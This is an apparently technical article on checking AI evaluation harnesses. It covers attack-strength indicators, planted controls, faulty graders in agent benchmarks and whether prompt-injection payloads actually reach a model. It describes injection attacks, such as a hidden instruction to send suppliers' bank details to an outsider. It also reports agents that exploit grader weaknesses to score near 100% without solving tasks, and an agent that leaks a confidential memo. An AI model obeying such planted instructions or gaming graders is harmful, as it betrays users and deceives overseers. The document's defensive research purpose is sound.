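| Random gradients | The error differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many random versions |
| Implementation error | The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a failed one | Return the best result |
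| Unfinished search | The attack was still making progress in its last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Attack ignores the defence | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the search |
| Search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no budget | Change what the attack tries to maximise |

At least one indicator fired for each of the first seven defences tested, most of which other researchers had already shown to be badly evaluated. Repairing the attacks lowered the defences' robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. For one defence, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 was enough to lower it from 48% to 0%. Two sound evaluations served as negative controls, one of an undefended classifier (0% robust accuracy) and one of an adversarially trained classifier (48%), and no indicator fired for either. Because the seven defences were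 chosen mainly for known flaws in their evaluations, the results show that the indicators can detect such flaws, but not how common the flaws are.

Six other models, most of them from a public robustness benchmark, all triggered the last indicator on at least some images. Their reported robustness may be too high, though Pintor and colleagues did not build the stronger attacks needed to measure by how much. Among models that do not classify images, a Windows malware detector triggered three indicators. An Android malware detector and a speech recogniser triggered none, and the attack reduced the accuracy of both to 0% at the largest budget tried.

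The implementation error was present in four of the most widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Their versions of PGD returned the last image in the search even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In the original evaluation of one defence, the attack discarded a success in this way on 33% of images. A team that checked its defence with two of these libraries would have got the same error in both results.

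Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a model is not proven robust just because it triggers none of the indicators. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise treating the five warning signs from 2018 as a sufficient test, because some misleading gradients show none of them. Carlini and colleagues had already described their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

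### Planting an adversarial example

Evaluators can also give an attack a positive control, which is a problem known to have a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, replaced the last layer of a defended classifier. They trained the new layer to give one label to pictures well inside the budget and another to selected pictures at its edge. Those edge pictures are adversarial examples by construction, so an adequate attack should find one.

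Researchers tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences by requiring each attack to find a planted example on 95% of images. Eleven evaluations failed. One attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because it took too few steps and its code let some of the classifier's internal statistics change during the attack. After both problems were fixed, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60% to 1% or less.

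Two flawed evaluations passed their positive controls. One control was too easy, since random changes alone solved it more than 75% of the time. In the other case, the attack worked, but the evaluation set it to move inputs away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the true label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The control could not reveal this because the modified classifier was always right before the attack, so the predicted and true labels always matched. A positive control therefore needs to be about as hard as the real test and to call the attack in the same way.

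### Weak tests and faulty tests

Both weak attacks and measurement faults produced inflated scores in these experiments. An attack is weak if, for example, it stops after ten steps because its designer thought ten would be enough. It is faulty if, for example, it finds an adversarial example but returns a different picture. There is a fault if the score would change once the code did exactly what the evaluators intended, whereas the test is weak if the score would change only after someone designed a better attack. Many evaluations have both problems, as the evaluation with the shifting target did.

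In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 language-model defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for the majority had reported near-zero attack success rates. Those original figures may well have been accurate counts of how often the earlier attacks worked. If so, the mistake was to treat them as evidence about attackers who adapt. A figure from a faulty pipeline, however, is wrong even for the attacks that the evaluators ran, so they have to discard it and run the test again.

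The sanity tests in the checklist detect both problems but don't distinguish between them. Carlini and colleagues also recommend running the attack on a similar model without the defence and on models already known to be broken. Success on these models suggests that the code works, as FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini did. The main remaining explanations for a failure against the defence are then a weak attack or real robustness.

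### What carries over to language models

Language models have no equivalent of the budget $\epsilon$. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that an image's correct label depends on the image, so researchers needed a budget to keep the correct label from changing. Harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so researchers let attackers of language models write anything. This leaves no budget to increase until an attack is mathematically certain to succeed. Three other quantities can partly replace the budget.

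The number of attempts is the closest substitute. An attacker with 100 attempts can stop after 10, so the share of targets broken within 100 attempts cannot be lower than the share broken within 10. If both figures come from the same run, this is true by arithmetic, so a violation would only reveal a bug in the totals. Separate runs test more of the pipeline. Doubling the number of attempts also helps detect a weak test, because a success rate that is still climbing means the attack had not reached its limit.

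The check on attacker access also applies to language models. Knowing the system's hidden instructions or the design of its filters shouldn't make an attacker less successful, since the attacker can ignore that knowledge. Attackers can also have more access than they did in the image experiments. Rando and colleagues note that researchers now consider attackers who retrain a language model or delete parts of it, which would have been a trivial way to defeat an image classifier. A trivial attack is useful for a sanity check because it should succeed. The closest equivalent to an unlimited attack is to retrain a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. If the 12-family suite still reports 0 harmful responses out of 600 for that copy, the pipeline is almost certainly broken. The harmful response rate need not reach 100%, because retraining can damage a model and some models lack the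 dangerous knowledge. This check requires access to the model's weights or to a retraining service, which many outside evaluators don't have.

Removing safeguards gives an undefended baseline, as in the runs of Opus 5's browser agent with its protective software off. Attacks should normally succeed more often without safeguards, but this isn't guaranteed, because a badly designed safeguard could introduce a weakness of its own.

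Violations are also harder to interpret in tests of language models. A classifier's label can simply be compared with the correct one, but judging whether a response is harmful requires a grader, which can make mistakes. Responses also vary from run to run, so small reversals mean little. Suppose attacks succeed on 6 of 50 prompts with limited access and on 2 of 50 with full access. If the level of access made no difference, a gap at least this large in the wrong direction would still occur about 13% of the time, given 8 successes in total. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so two runs a week apart may not have tested the same system.

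A broken pipeline that always reports 0% attack success can also pass any test that only requires the success rate not to fall as the attacker gets more access or more attempts, since it reports 0% for both 10 attempts and 1,000. Only a positive control, such as the retrained copy or a vulnerable undefended baseline, can expose the fault. A 0% result on that control still does not show whether the attack failed to reach the model or the grader missed the result. Finding out requires controls on the separate parts of the harness.

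## Testing the harness with known answers and deliberate faults

Known-answer controls test a harness. Evaluators can test the controls by deliberately breaking part of the harness and checking whether the controls flag the fault, since a control that has never flagged a fault may be unable to.

Engineers call deliberate breakage "fault injection." A common form is mutation testing, which *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes. An engineer makes a small change to a program, such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another, and reruns the program's tests on the altered copy, or mutant. The tests "kill" the mutant if their output changes. A surviving mutant exposes a gap in the tests. The share of mutants killed is a standard measure of how good the tests are.

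In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) argues that people rarely think to test a benchmark's grader because it defines success. Chen tested one and traced a fault that had raised the success rate in Chen's own experiments from 65.5% to 94.3%.

### Grading an agent by its database

The grader belonged to τ-bench, a test of customer service agents that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the company Sierra. The agent under test talks to a customer played by a language model and uses tools to look up and change records in a database. It has to follow written rules, for example about which plane tickets are refundable. The original version has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline.

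In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other products, and will settle for whichever saves more money. To pass, the agent must record the return of the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and tell the customer two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The grader computes

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that a reference solution produces. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 without fully succeeding, for instance if it makes the right change without asking the customer to confirm.

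### Agents that should score 100% or 0%

The simplest known-answer controls for a benchmark like this are two artificial agents, one that carries out the reference solution and must pass every task, and one that does nothing and should fail every task.

τ-bench did badly on the second control. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In these tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. A good agent looks up the ticket, applies the rule and declines. An agent that does nothing leaves the same database behind. On the airline tasks it beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

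Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its requirements include providing an automatic solver that shows the tasks are solvable, investigating odd results in pilot runs, and publishing the score of a trivial agent. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks. Only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, met the last requirement, and only because they counted a search engine as a trivial agent.

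Investigating an odd result exposed a flaw in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In trial runs, agents succeeded at one type of attack so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. The grader counted any contact with a certain server as proof that the agent had made the website contact it, but agents could also contact the server directly. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues fixed this flaw.

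Some newer benchmarks report both controls. *Anchor* (2026) reports them for ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in business software. The reference solution earned full marks on every task, and doing nothing earned zero on every task.

The reference solution can fail too. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work on a computer's command line. In that setup, the solutions failed the tasks' tests on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more, and one environment did not build. Without this control, evaluators would probably have blamed those 33 failures on the agent they were testing.

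An empty submission failed the other 33 tasks, as it should. *Veritas* then used a harder control with 133 altered versions of the reference solutions, some cut short or missing a line. The official tests accepted 44, but only 34 of those still met every requirement, so the tests wrongly accepted 10. A grader that rejects empty submissions can therefore still accept ones that are nearly right.

An agent that exploits weaknesses in the scoring without solving any tasks should score 0%. This makes it a negative control that can show whether a grader rewards cheating, which a do-nothing agent can't. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes such an agent, which scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use. In a follow-up, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026)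 got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks in the same way. They recommend that developers run hostile agents like these before releasing a benchmark.

### Eight checks and 21 faulty graders

Chen wrote eight checks for a grader. Five are invariants (rules that must hold for every task) about what grading does to the database, and three are known-answer controls. To run the checks, Chen needed four operations from the benchmark: start a fresh episode, take a fingerprint of the database, call the grader, and identify the grader's code to swap in a faulty version.

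Chen then built 21 faulty graders, which fall into seven classes:

- graders that change the database and never restore it
- graders that restore it only if nothing goes wrong
- graders that restore the database but not the record of the agent's actions
- graders whose verdict depends on the order of the episodes, because of a cache
- graders that pass everything
- graders that ignore the database
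- graders that reject correct answers over small differences in wording

Chen tried each fault on τ-bench's shop and airline domains and on a small domain written for the purpose, which made 63 combinations. In six of them, Chen's probes found no difference in behaviour between the faulty grader and the original, so Chen left them out of the main count. The checks detected 54 of the remaining 57 and raised no false alarm on a repaired version of the grader.

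| Check | What must hold | Combinations that only this check caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grade once | Grading leaves the database as it was | 0 |
| Grade twice | Both gradings give the same verdict and leave the same database | 0 |
| Change the order | The order of grading does not affect the verdict | 9 |
| Crash the grader | The database returns to its earlier state and the error is visible | 6 |
| End the session | The database still holds what the agent left, with no later actions in the record | 0 |
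| No real work | An episode fails if the agent did nothing, or gave the required information without making the required changes | 15 |
| Reference solution | It passes | 0 |
| Alternative spelling | An accepted variant of a required answer passes | 5 |

Four of the eight checks each caught at least one fault that all the others missed. The other four caught only faults that another check also caught. The invariants and the controls can't replace each other, because the invariants miss a grader that passes everything without touching the database, and the controls miss one that corrupts the database but still returns the right verdict.

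Chen made up all 21 faults, so 54 out of 57 doesn't estimate how many unknown faults the checks would find. The shop and the airline also use the same grading code, so the three targets are less varied than they sound.

The three misses were all the same fault, on three targets. One check makes the grader crash halfway through and passes only if the error is reported. The faulty grader caught its own error and carried on, so the check detected no crash and recorded "not applicable". Real harnesses contain such code, including one described earlier that caught its parser's errors and silently substituted a middling score. A team can catch this fault by treating "not applicable" as an alarm whenever a check is supposed to create the condition it tests.

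Chen's summary by class would have hidden the miss, since the checks detected at least one fault in every class on every target.

### How a correct grader produced wrong scores

The real fault came from the way τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database. It went as follows:

1. When the session ends, the grader takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it, and takes a second fingerprint.
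3. It compares the two and returns a verdict, which is correct. But it does not restore the agent's version, so the database still contains the reference solution.
4. Chen's harness graded each episode again after the session had ended. This time the first fingerprint came from the reference solution, which naturally matched itself, and the episode passed.

τ-bench's own software uses the verdict from step 3 and never looks at the database again, so the fault does not affect it. Chen assigns the unsafe side effect to τ-bench and the late second reading to Chen's own harness, and does not claim that τ-bench's own software inflates scores. Each piece of code worked well enough alone, and a review of either one could easily have missed the problem.

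The fault affected an experiment with 4,320 episodes, in which four agents served simulated customers on 30 shop tasks. The harness recorded a correct final database in 4,194 episodes. Chen could not repeat the episodes, because the models give different answers each time, but the harness had saved every tool call. Chen replayed these calls on a clean database and compared the result with the reference solution. The database was correct in 2,883 episodes. The overall success rate, which also requires the right information in the agent's messages, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

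There is good evidence that the replay is accurate. All 33,402 tool responses matched the saved ones character for character. In 137 episodes, the agent ran out of steps, so the session did not end normally and the fault did not apply. The replay gave the same verdict as the original grading in all 137. Across all episodes, 1,244 changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, as one would expect from a fault that can only turn failures into successes.

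The correction also changed the order of the agents:

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third after the correction. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful, but it now trailed that model by 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). The two leading Qwen models were too close to rank. A fault that inflates every score can also change which system looks best, because it hides more failures for systems that fail more often.

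Either of two quick checks would have exposed the fault. The first is to grade a failed episode twice, since the verdict changes from fail to pass. The second is to run an agent that only says goodbye on a task that requires a change to the database. The agent should fail, but it passes. This check wouldn't expose the fault on a task where the correct response is to change nothing, because the agent would pass anyway.

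Chen also tried to run the checks on AppWorld, an independently built agent benchmark, but could not. The reference solution control needs the correct final state, which AppWorld builds only inside its own run loop, where an outside harness can't access it. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. Such audits would be much easier if benchmark developers let outsiders run the reference solution and inspect the result.

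Tools, like graders, can be faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 tools that are supposed to change data in four benchmarks, and confirmed seven defects. In one clinical benchmark, the tool for changing patient records returns a success message to the agent for every change, although by design it writes nothing. The grader accepts this message as evidence that the change was made. Rerunning the benchmark would not reveal the defect, because it occurs every time.

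### Safety tests reward doing nothing

If a test only counts harmful behaviour, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score whether the harness works or detects nothing. This agent can't reveal faults that make a safety suite miss harmful behaviour, so evaluators need a control that a working harness must mark as harmful.

Even when the harness works, a model can score as safe because it isn't capable enough to do harm. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran several agent safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models they compared across three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1. This small model may have scored well partly because it couldn't finish the tasks.

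The same model's attack success rate depends heavily on how the harness treats invalid runs. In InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection, only 116 of the model's 300 outputs were valid, and the attack succeeded in 68% of those. The rate would have been 26% if the harness had counted the other 184 as safe, and 88% if it had counted them as successful attacks. An evaluator can check which rule the harness applies by giving it an empty output and an error message with known correct verdicts.

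A grader can also err in the other direction. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and scores it by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct). Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of records that really are unsafe, $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}.$$

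In R-Judge $\pi$ is 0.527, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues found that this score beats five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A grader that calls everything harmful would likewise pass any check with only harmful examples, so evaluators also need harmless ones.

The fault in Chen's experiment made the agents seem to succeed because the leftover database contained the correct solution. In a safety test, the fault would have had the opposite effect. Some prompt injection tests inspect the environment after the run, for example to check whether the agent sent money to the attacker. If the harness reset the database before grading, the record of the payment would disappear and every attack would seem to have failed.

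### A minimum set of controls

Five controls cover most of the faults described so far. Each has a verdict that a working harness must return.

| Control | Required verdict | Faults it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A planted harmful output | Harmful | A grader that calls everything safe, a parser that defaults to "safe", or a total that loses harmful verdicts |
| A benign output | Safe | A grader that flags everything, or everything except refusals |
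| An empty output | Invalid | Missing answers that count as safe |
| An error message | Invalid | Failed requests that count as refusals |
| A model known to comply | Harmful for most prompts in every family | Lost attack text, a broken template, wrong settings, or any fault in grading |

For the first four, the evaluator replaces the model with a stub, a few lines of code that return fixed text. The text passes through the same grader, parser and aggregation as a real answer. Pasting it into the grader by hand would skip the surrounding code, where many of the faults are.

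The planted output should resemble what the tested model would write if it complied. In the fraud family, that might be a phishing message with a polite introduction and a warning at the end. A blatant example can make the control too easy to pass. One flawed evaluation of an image classifier passed its positive control for this reason. Each family needs its own example if the families use different graders or instructions. A single flagged example shows only that the grader can detect harm, and measuring its recall takes many more.

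The benign output should be a helpful answer to a harmless request rather than a refusal, because a grader that confuses compliance with harm will still score a refusal correctly. The error message should be a real one from the provider, since an invented one may have a different format and take a different path through the code.

The model known to comply can be a retrained copy, as described earlier, or an open model without safety training. The test doesn't need many prompts. If the model complies 80% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance that it refuses five prompts in a row is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. With five prompts from each of the 12 families, 60 in all, the chance that it refuses all five in at least one family is about 0.4% if the harness is working.

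Together, the results help locate a fault. If the harness flags the planted output but reports no harm from the compliant model, the grader probably works and the problem lies earlier, perhaps in the prompt template or the output limit. If it misses both, the grader or the code after it is the first place to look.

The set has gaps. The compliant model usually has its own connection and settings, so it may not reveal a fault in the connection or settings of the model under test. To check those, the evaluator can replace the attack text with a harmless request, such as an instruction to repeat an unusual word, and see whether the word appears in the response. Running each control only once may also miss a cache that returns old verdicts. Grading the same saved outputs again in a different order should expose it.

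A team should also break a copy of the harness to test its controls. Renaming the field that holds the attack text should make the compliant model's harmful answers disappear, while the four fixed texts still get the right verdicts because they bypass the template. Limiting answers to a single token doesn't trigger the rule for empty outputs, so again only the compliant model reveals the problem. If the team revokes the grader's access key, the planted harmful output should come back as invalid. If it comes back as "safe", the harness would also report an ASR of 0% whenever the grader was unavailable.

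## Prompt-injection experiments: did the attack reach the model?

A stub that returns fixed text tests only the parts of a harness that run after the model answers. Prompt-injection tests can go wrong much earlier, because the agent has to come across the attack rather than receive it directly from the evaluator.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. In an example from Shaw, a user asks an agent to check a list of suppliers against a database, and the list contains a hidden instruction to send the suppliers' bank details to an outsider. The model receives the user's request and the list as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which parts to obey. It may follow the hidden instruction and tell the user only that the check is finished.

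### Four links between payload and verdict

A prompt-injection test measures resistance only if the agent opens the poisoned material, the payload enters the model's input, the agent is able to carry out the instruction, and the grader would recognise the harmful act. If any of these conditions fails, the harness will usually record a failed attack, just as it does when an agent reads the instruction and ignores it.

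| Link | How it can break | Evidence that it held |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the material | It finishes the task without needing the poisoned file | A logged tool call that returned the file |
| The payload enters the input | The harness never plants it, or a filter removes it | The payload's text in the saved model input |
| The agent could act | It lacks the tool or cannot write a valid tool call | Ordinary tasks completed with the same tools |
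| The grader would recognise the act | The success condition names a tool that does not exist | A planted example of the act that the grader flags |

A delivery check covers the first two links. Provided that the grader raises no false alarms, the ASR is a product:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(\text{delivered}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{delivered}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{followed}).$$

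Evaluators usually want the middle factor, and even that one mixes the agent's willingness with its ability.

The first factor can be surprisingly small. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted instructions and other hazards in nine simulated apps and recorded whether each text appeared in what the agent read. When all the hazards were present, the injected instruction reached the agent in 56.0% of runs, averaged over 16 models. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs, but in 19.5% of the runs where they had read it. In about half of the runs where the agent didn't follow the instruction, it had never seen it, though a simple count would include those runs as resistance. More capable agents also read more of the planted text, so a weak agent may have a low ASR partly because it reads less.

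*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied how far into a task the payload appeared. A GPT-4o-mini agent worked through 20 office scenarios, with the payload placed in the result of the first tool in the sequence, then the second, and so on up to the fifth.

| Payload position | Followed | Resisted | Never reached | ASR, all runs | ASR, runs that reached it |
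|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

Moving the payload from the first position to the second cut the attack success rate (ASR) by two thirds. Most of the drop came from fewer agents reaching the payload, since those that reached it followed it almost as often as before. Every scenario needed only three tools, so the two zeros at the bottom are based on 40 runs in which agents encountered the payload only five times.

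Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% at every position. With the payload in the first position, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so the evidence of resistance comes from the other 11. With zero successes in 11 runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the ASR is 24%, compared with the 14% it would be for zero in 20.

Rashidi counted tool calls to decide whether the payload had reached an agent. This is only a proxy, because agents can call tools out of order. In one scenario, the agent went straight to the poisoned third tool. Searching the saved model input for the payload is more reliable.

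### Four defects in one benchmark

Shaw audited a prompt-injection benchmark and found four defects, mainly by reading its source code against its data. All of them produced believable numbers.

The first was the delivery fault described earlier, which silently dropped 39 of the 43 payloads. Those runs instead used a shared default environment containing a single crude payload, so most of the suite tested the same attack.

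The second defect was in the grader, which counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what it did with that tool. Legitimate tasks often required the same tool, so an agent that ignored the injection and ran the database query its user had asked for could count as compromised. When Shaw graded 258 saved attack runs from a corrected harness by tool name, the attack success rate was 21.7%. Grading the same runs by what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%, or three successful attacks.

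The third defect affected the false-rejection rate, which is meant to measure how often a defence blocks legitimate work. All the tasks shared a handful of emails and files and one database table, so some failed because a file they needed did not exist, and the harness counted these failures as rejections by the defence. This defect showed up as a high false-rejection rate in runs where there was no defence to reject anything. Over 282 ordinary runs on the corrected harness, separating out such failures lowered the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. In Shaw's test, the model Gemma 4 12B made valid tool calls on all ten simple tasks, although an earlier report had concluded from a 100% false-rejection rate that it could not use tools.

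Finally, the benchmark saved only percentages, with no record of individual runs. Its significance tests used counts reconstructed from rounded percentages. Without those records, readers of the published results could not have discovered the other three defects.

Shaw's replacement harness requires an exact address for each payload and aborts the run if the address does not exist. Each scenario has its own files and its own success condition, which specifies what the agent must do with the tool. Before any run, the harness rejects scenarios that could not measure anything, such as those where the payload sits in a file the task never requires or the attacker's goal involves a tool the agent doesn't have. It also saves a full trace of every run.

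### A zero that holds up

The largest correction was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The audited benchmark had reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.8% for it, equivalent to 27 of 43 attacks. On the corrected harness, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. A zero could easily come from a new fault, so each step of the pipeline needs checking.

In 41 of the 43 runs, the agent called the tool that returned the poisoned material, and the harness would have aborted if it had failed to plant the payload there. The agent could also act, since it made valid tool calls on all ten simple tasks, completed 11 of 12 ordinary ones, and finished the legitimate part of the task in 72% of the attack runs. The grader could recognise a successful attack. It flagged three among the 258 runs, all against another model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

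The grader is the least tested link. Each scenario has its own success condition, and at most three of the 43 conditions were met. A planted log for each scenario, showing the agent doing what the attacker wanted, would test the rest. But the evidence for the other links is good, and it is hard to see how a fault could have hidden widespread compliance, so the result of zero successes is probably genuine. With 41 encounters, it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% for attacks like these. Shaw does not call the model safe, because the attacks were subtle and a cruder one might work.

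The faults in the old benchmark made this model look much more vulnerable than it was. Undelivered payloads normally lower the attack success rate (ASR), but here a crude default payload was sent instead, and the grader mistook ordinary tool use for compromise. Because the old benchmark saved no traces, nobody can tell how many of the 27 reported successes were real or how much each fault contributed.

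Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, by contrast, made no valid tool calls on the ten simple tasks, so Shaw reports its security as "unmeasurable".

### Recording what did not arrive

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) builds these distinctions into a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt-injection tests. MetaPI first runs the agent without an attack and chooses a piece of text from what the agent read. In the attack run, it checks each tool result for that text and inserts the payload the first time the text appears. MetaPI labels the attack "not delivered" if the agent takes a different route and the text never appears, or if inserting the payload would corrupt the tool result.

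MetaPI also runs each task without a payload, under the same defence. If the agent meets the attack's success condition anyway, the toolkit excludes the attack from scoring. This negative control would have caught many of the errors from Shaw's second defect, because an agent doing its normal work would have triggered the grader. MetaPI has separate labels for runs that crash and runs whose grader returns no verdict.

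For attacks that aim at a particular tool call, the grader records whether the agent made the call the attacker wanted, used the right tool with the wrong details, or never used the tool. The second outcome may be a near miss, which suggests that the payload arrived and had some influence, or it may be normal behaviour. For example, if the user asks for a payment and the attacker wants to change the amount, an agent that ignores the attack will still use the payment tool, but with the user's amount. When searching for better payloads, MetaPI therefore gives partial credit only for changes from the run without an attack.

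Partial compliance is also harder to grade consistently than full success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two grading methods to 14,560 runs. The methods gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%).

Wang and colleagues report two versions of the ASR. If $S$ of $N$ attacks succeed and $U$ never reach the place where the payload would go, then

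$$\text{net ASR} = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \text{effective ASR} = \frac{S}{N-U}.$$

The two can differ greatly. Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to treat outside text as data, and CaMeL is a defence that plans the whole task before reading any outside text. The results below come from AppWorld, which tests personal assistants, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks.

| System and benchmark | Net ASR | Effective ASR | Score on ordinary tasks |
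|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, AppWorld | 24/48 = 50.0% | 24/41 = 58.5% | 82.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign, AppWorld | 1/48 = 2.1% | 1/4 = 25.0% | 22.9% |
| CaMeL, AppWorld | 0/48 = 0% | 0/20 = 0% | 33.7% |
| CaMeL, Terminal-Bench | 0/45 = 0% | 0/0, undefined | 0.0% |

Meta-SecAlign's 2.1% looks excellent until one learns that 44 of the 48 attacks never reached their place in the task. On Terminal-Bench, CaMeL's perfect score contains no evidence of resistance at all. The last column gives a warning in both cases, because an agent that can't do its job rarely gets far enough to meet an attack. (Meta-SecAlign also uses a different underlying model from the other rows, which makes direct comparison difficult.)

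Net ASR is useful in practice because a defence that keeps an agent away from poisoned material makes its user safer. But it provides little evidence of what the agent would do on meeting the payload. Effective ASR is better for that, although it has two problems. First, it compares defences on different subsets of attacks, and these can be tiny. One success in four attacks is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. Second, it excludes only runs confirmed not to have reached the payload's position, so crashed runs still count as unsuccessful attacks.

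In Wang and colleagues' setup, the harness could insert a payload into the text of a tool result and mark it as delivered while CaMeL worked from a separate, unaltered copy of that result. A delivery check that reads the model's input would catch this failure, but one that relies on the harness's own flag would miss it.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to automated red-teaming services, which are programs that generate attacks and deliver them to an agent. The benchmark lets these services attack ten real applications. It records the status of each run separately from the verdict and does not count a timeout or delivery failure as evidence of resistance. When a run finishes without a violation, Zhou and colleagues conclude only that the service did not demonstrate that attack under those conditions.

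One of their case studies shows why a timeout should not count as resistance. An agent refused an ordinary group member's early requests for a confidential memo, then disclosed its protected contents after the fifth of five permitted messages. If the run had timed out after the fourth, a harness that counted timeouts that way would have recorded a success for the agent.

### Switching the defence off

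If every payload reaches a defended agent but no attack succeeds, the defence may have stopped the attacks, or they may not have worked even without it. Running the same attacks on the undefended agent can distinguish these two cases.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of agents in which one retrieves documents, another reviews the proposed action and a third carries it out. The protections are at the last step, where software requires a signed approval and checks the action against a separate policy. One attack replaced the reviewer with a compromised program that approved everything. The other put a forged approval in a retrieved document. The table gives the share of unsafe tasks that led to an unauthorised action. There were 24 such tasks, each run three times.

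| Attack | Protections off | Protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised reviewer | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | 0% | 0% |

The first row is good evidence that the protections work, and it shows that the harness could detect an unauthorised action. The zero on the right of the second row is not evidence either way, because the protections had nothing to stop. Without the baseline, readers could not tell the two zeros in the right-hand column apart.

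The forged approval failed because the reviewer distrusted it. This distrust also led the reviewer to block 59% of legitimate tasks when the protections were off. Safin and colleagues suggest that the forgery was too conspicuous, and a further experiment fits this explanation. With the protections on, they added a filter that removed most of the forged claims before the reviewer saw them. The reviewer's false rejections fell from 49% to 7%, but it approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, compared with none before. The protections stopped the resulting actions at the last step.

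*SearchInject* (2026) tests a defence for AI search that removes poisoned pages before the model reads them. Without the defence, all 104 planted pages appeared among the top five results. The defence removed the planted instruction in 83 cases, which clearly reduced how often the attack reached the model. But the undefended models produced no confirmed hijacks, so the paper rightly does not estimate any reduction in attack success.

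A baseline slightly above zero is not much better. On Shaw's harness, one of 43 attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.6 Terra, and none succeeded when a defence limited which tools the agent could use. The difference could easily be due to chance. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a fall from 60% to 35% would take 62 attack scenarios in each condition.

### Delivered, but to little effect

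A passed delivery check shows that the model received the payload, but not that the attack was any good. In *GRAD*, Song, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an undefended agent based on DeepSeek Flash on AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark. The agent completed 97% of its ordinary tasks. They verified delivery in all 70 attack runs, but only one attack succeeded, an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.4%. A second set of runs used an adapted version of the benchmark's own attack. None of the 94 recorded runs succeeded, although an automatic check found the payload in 87 of them.

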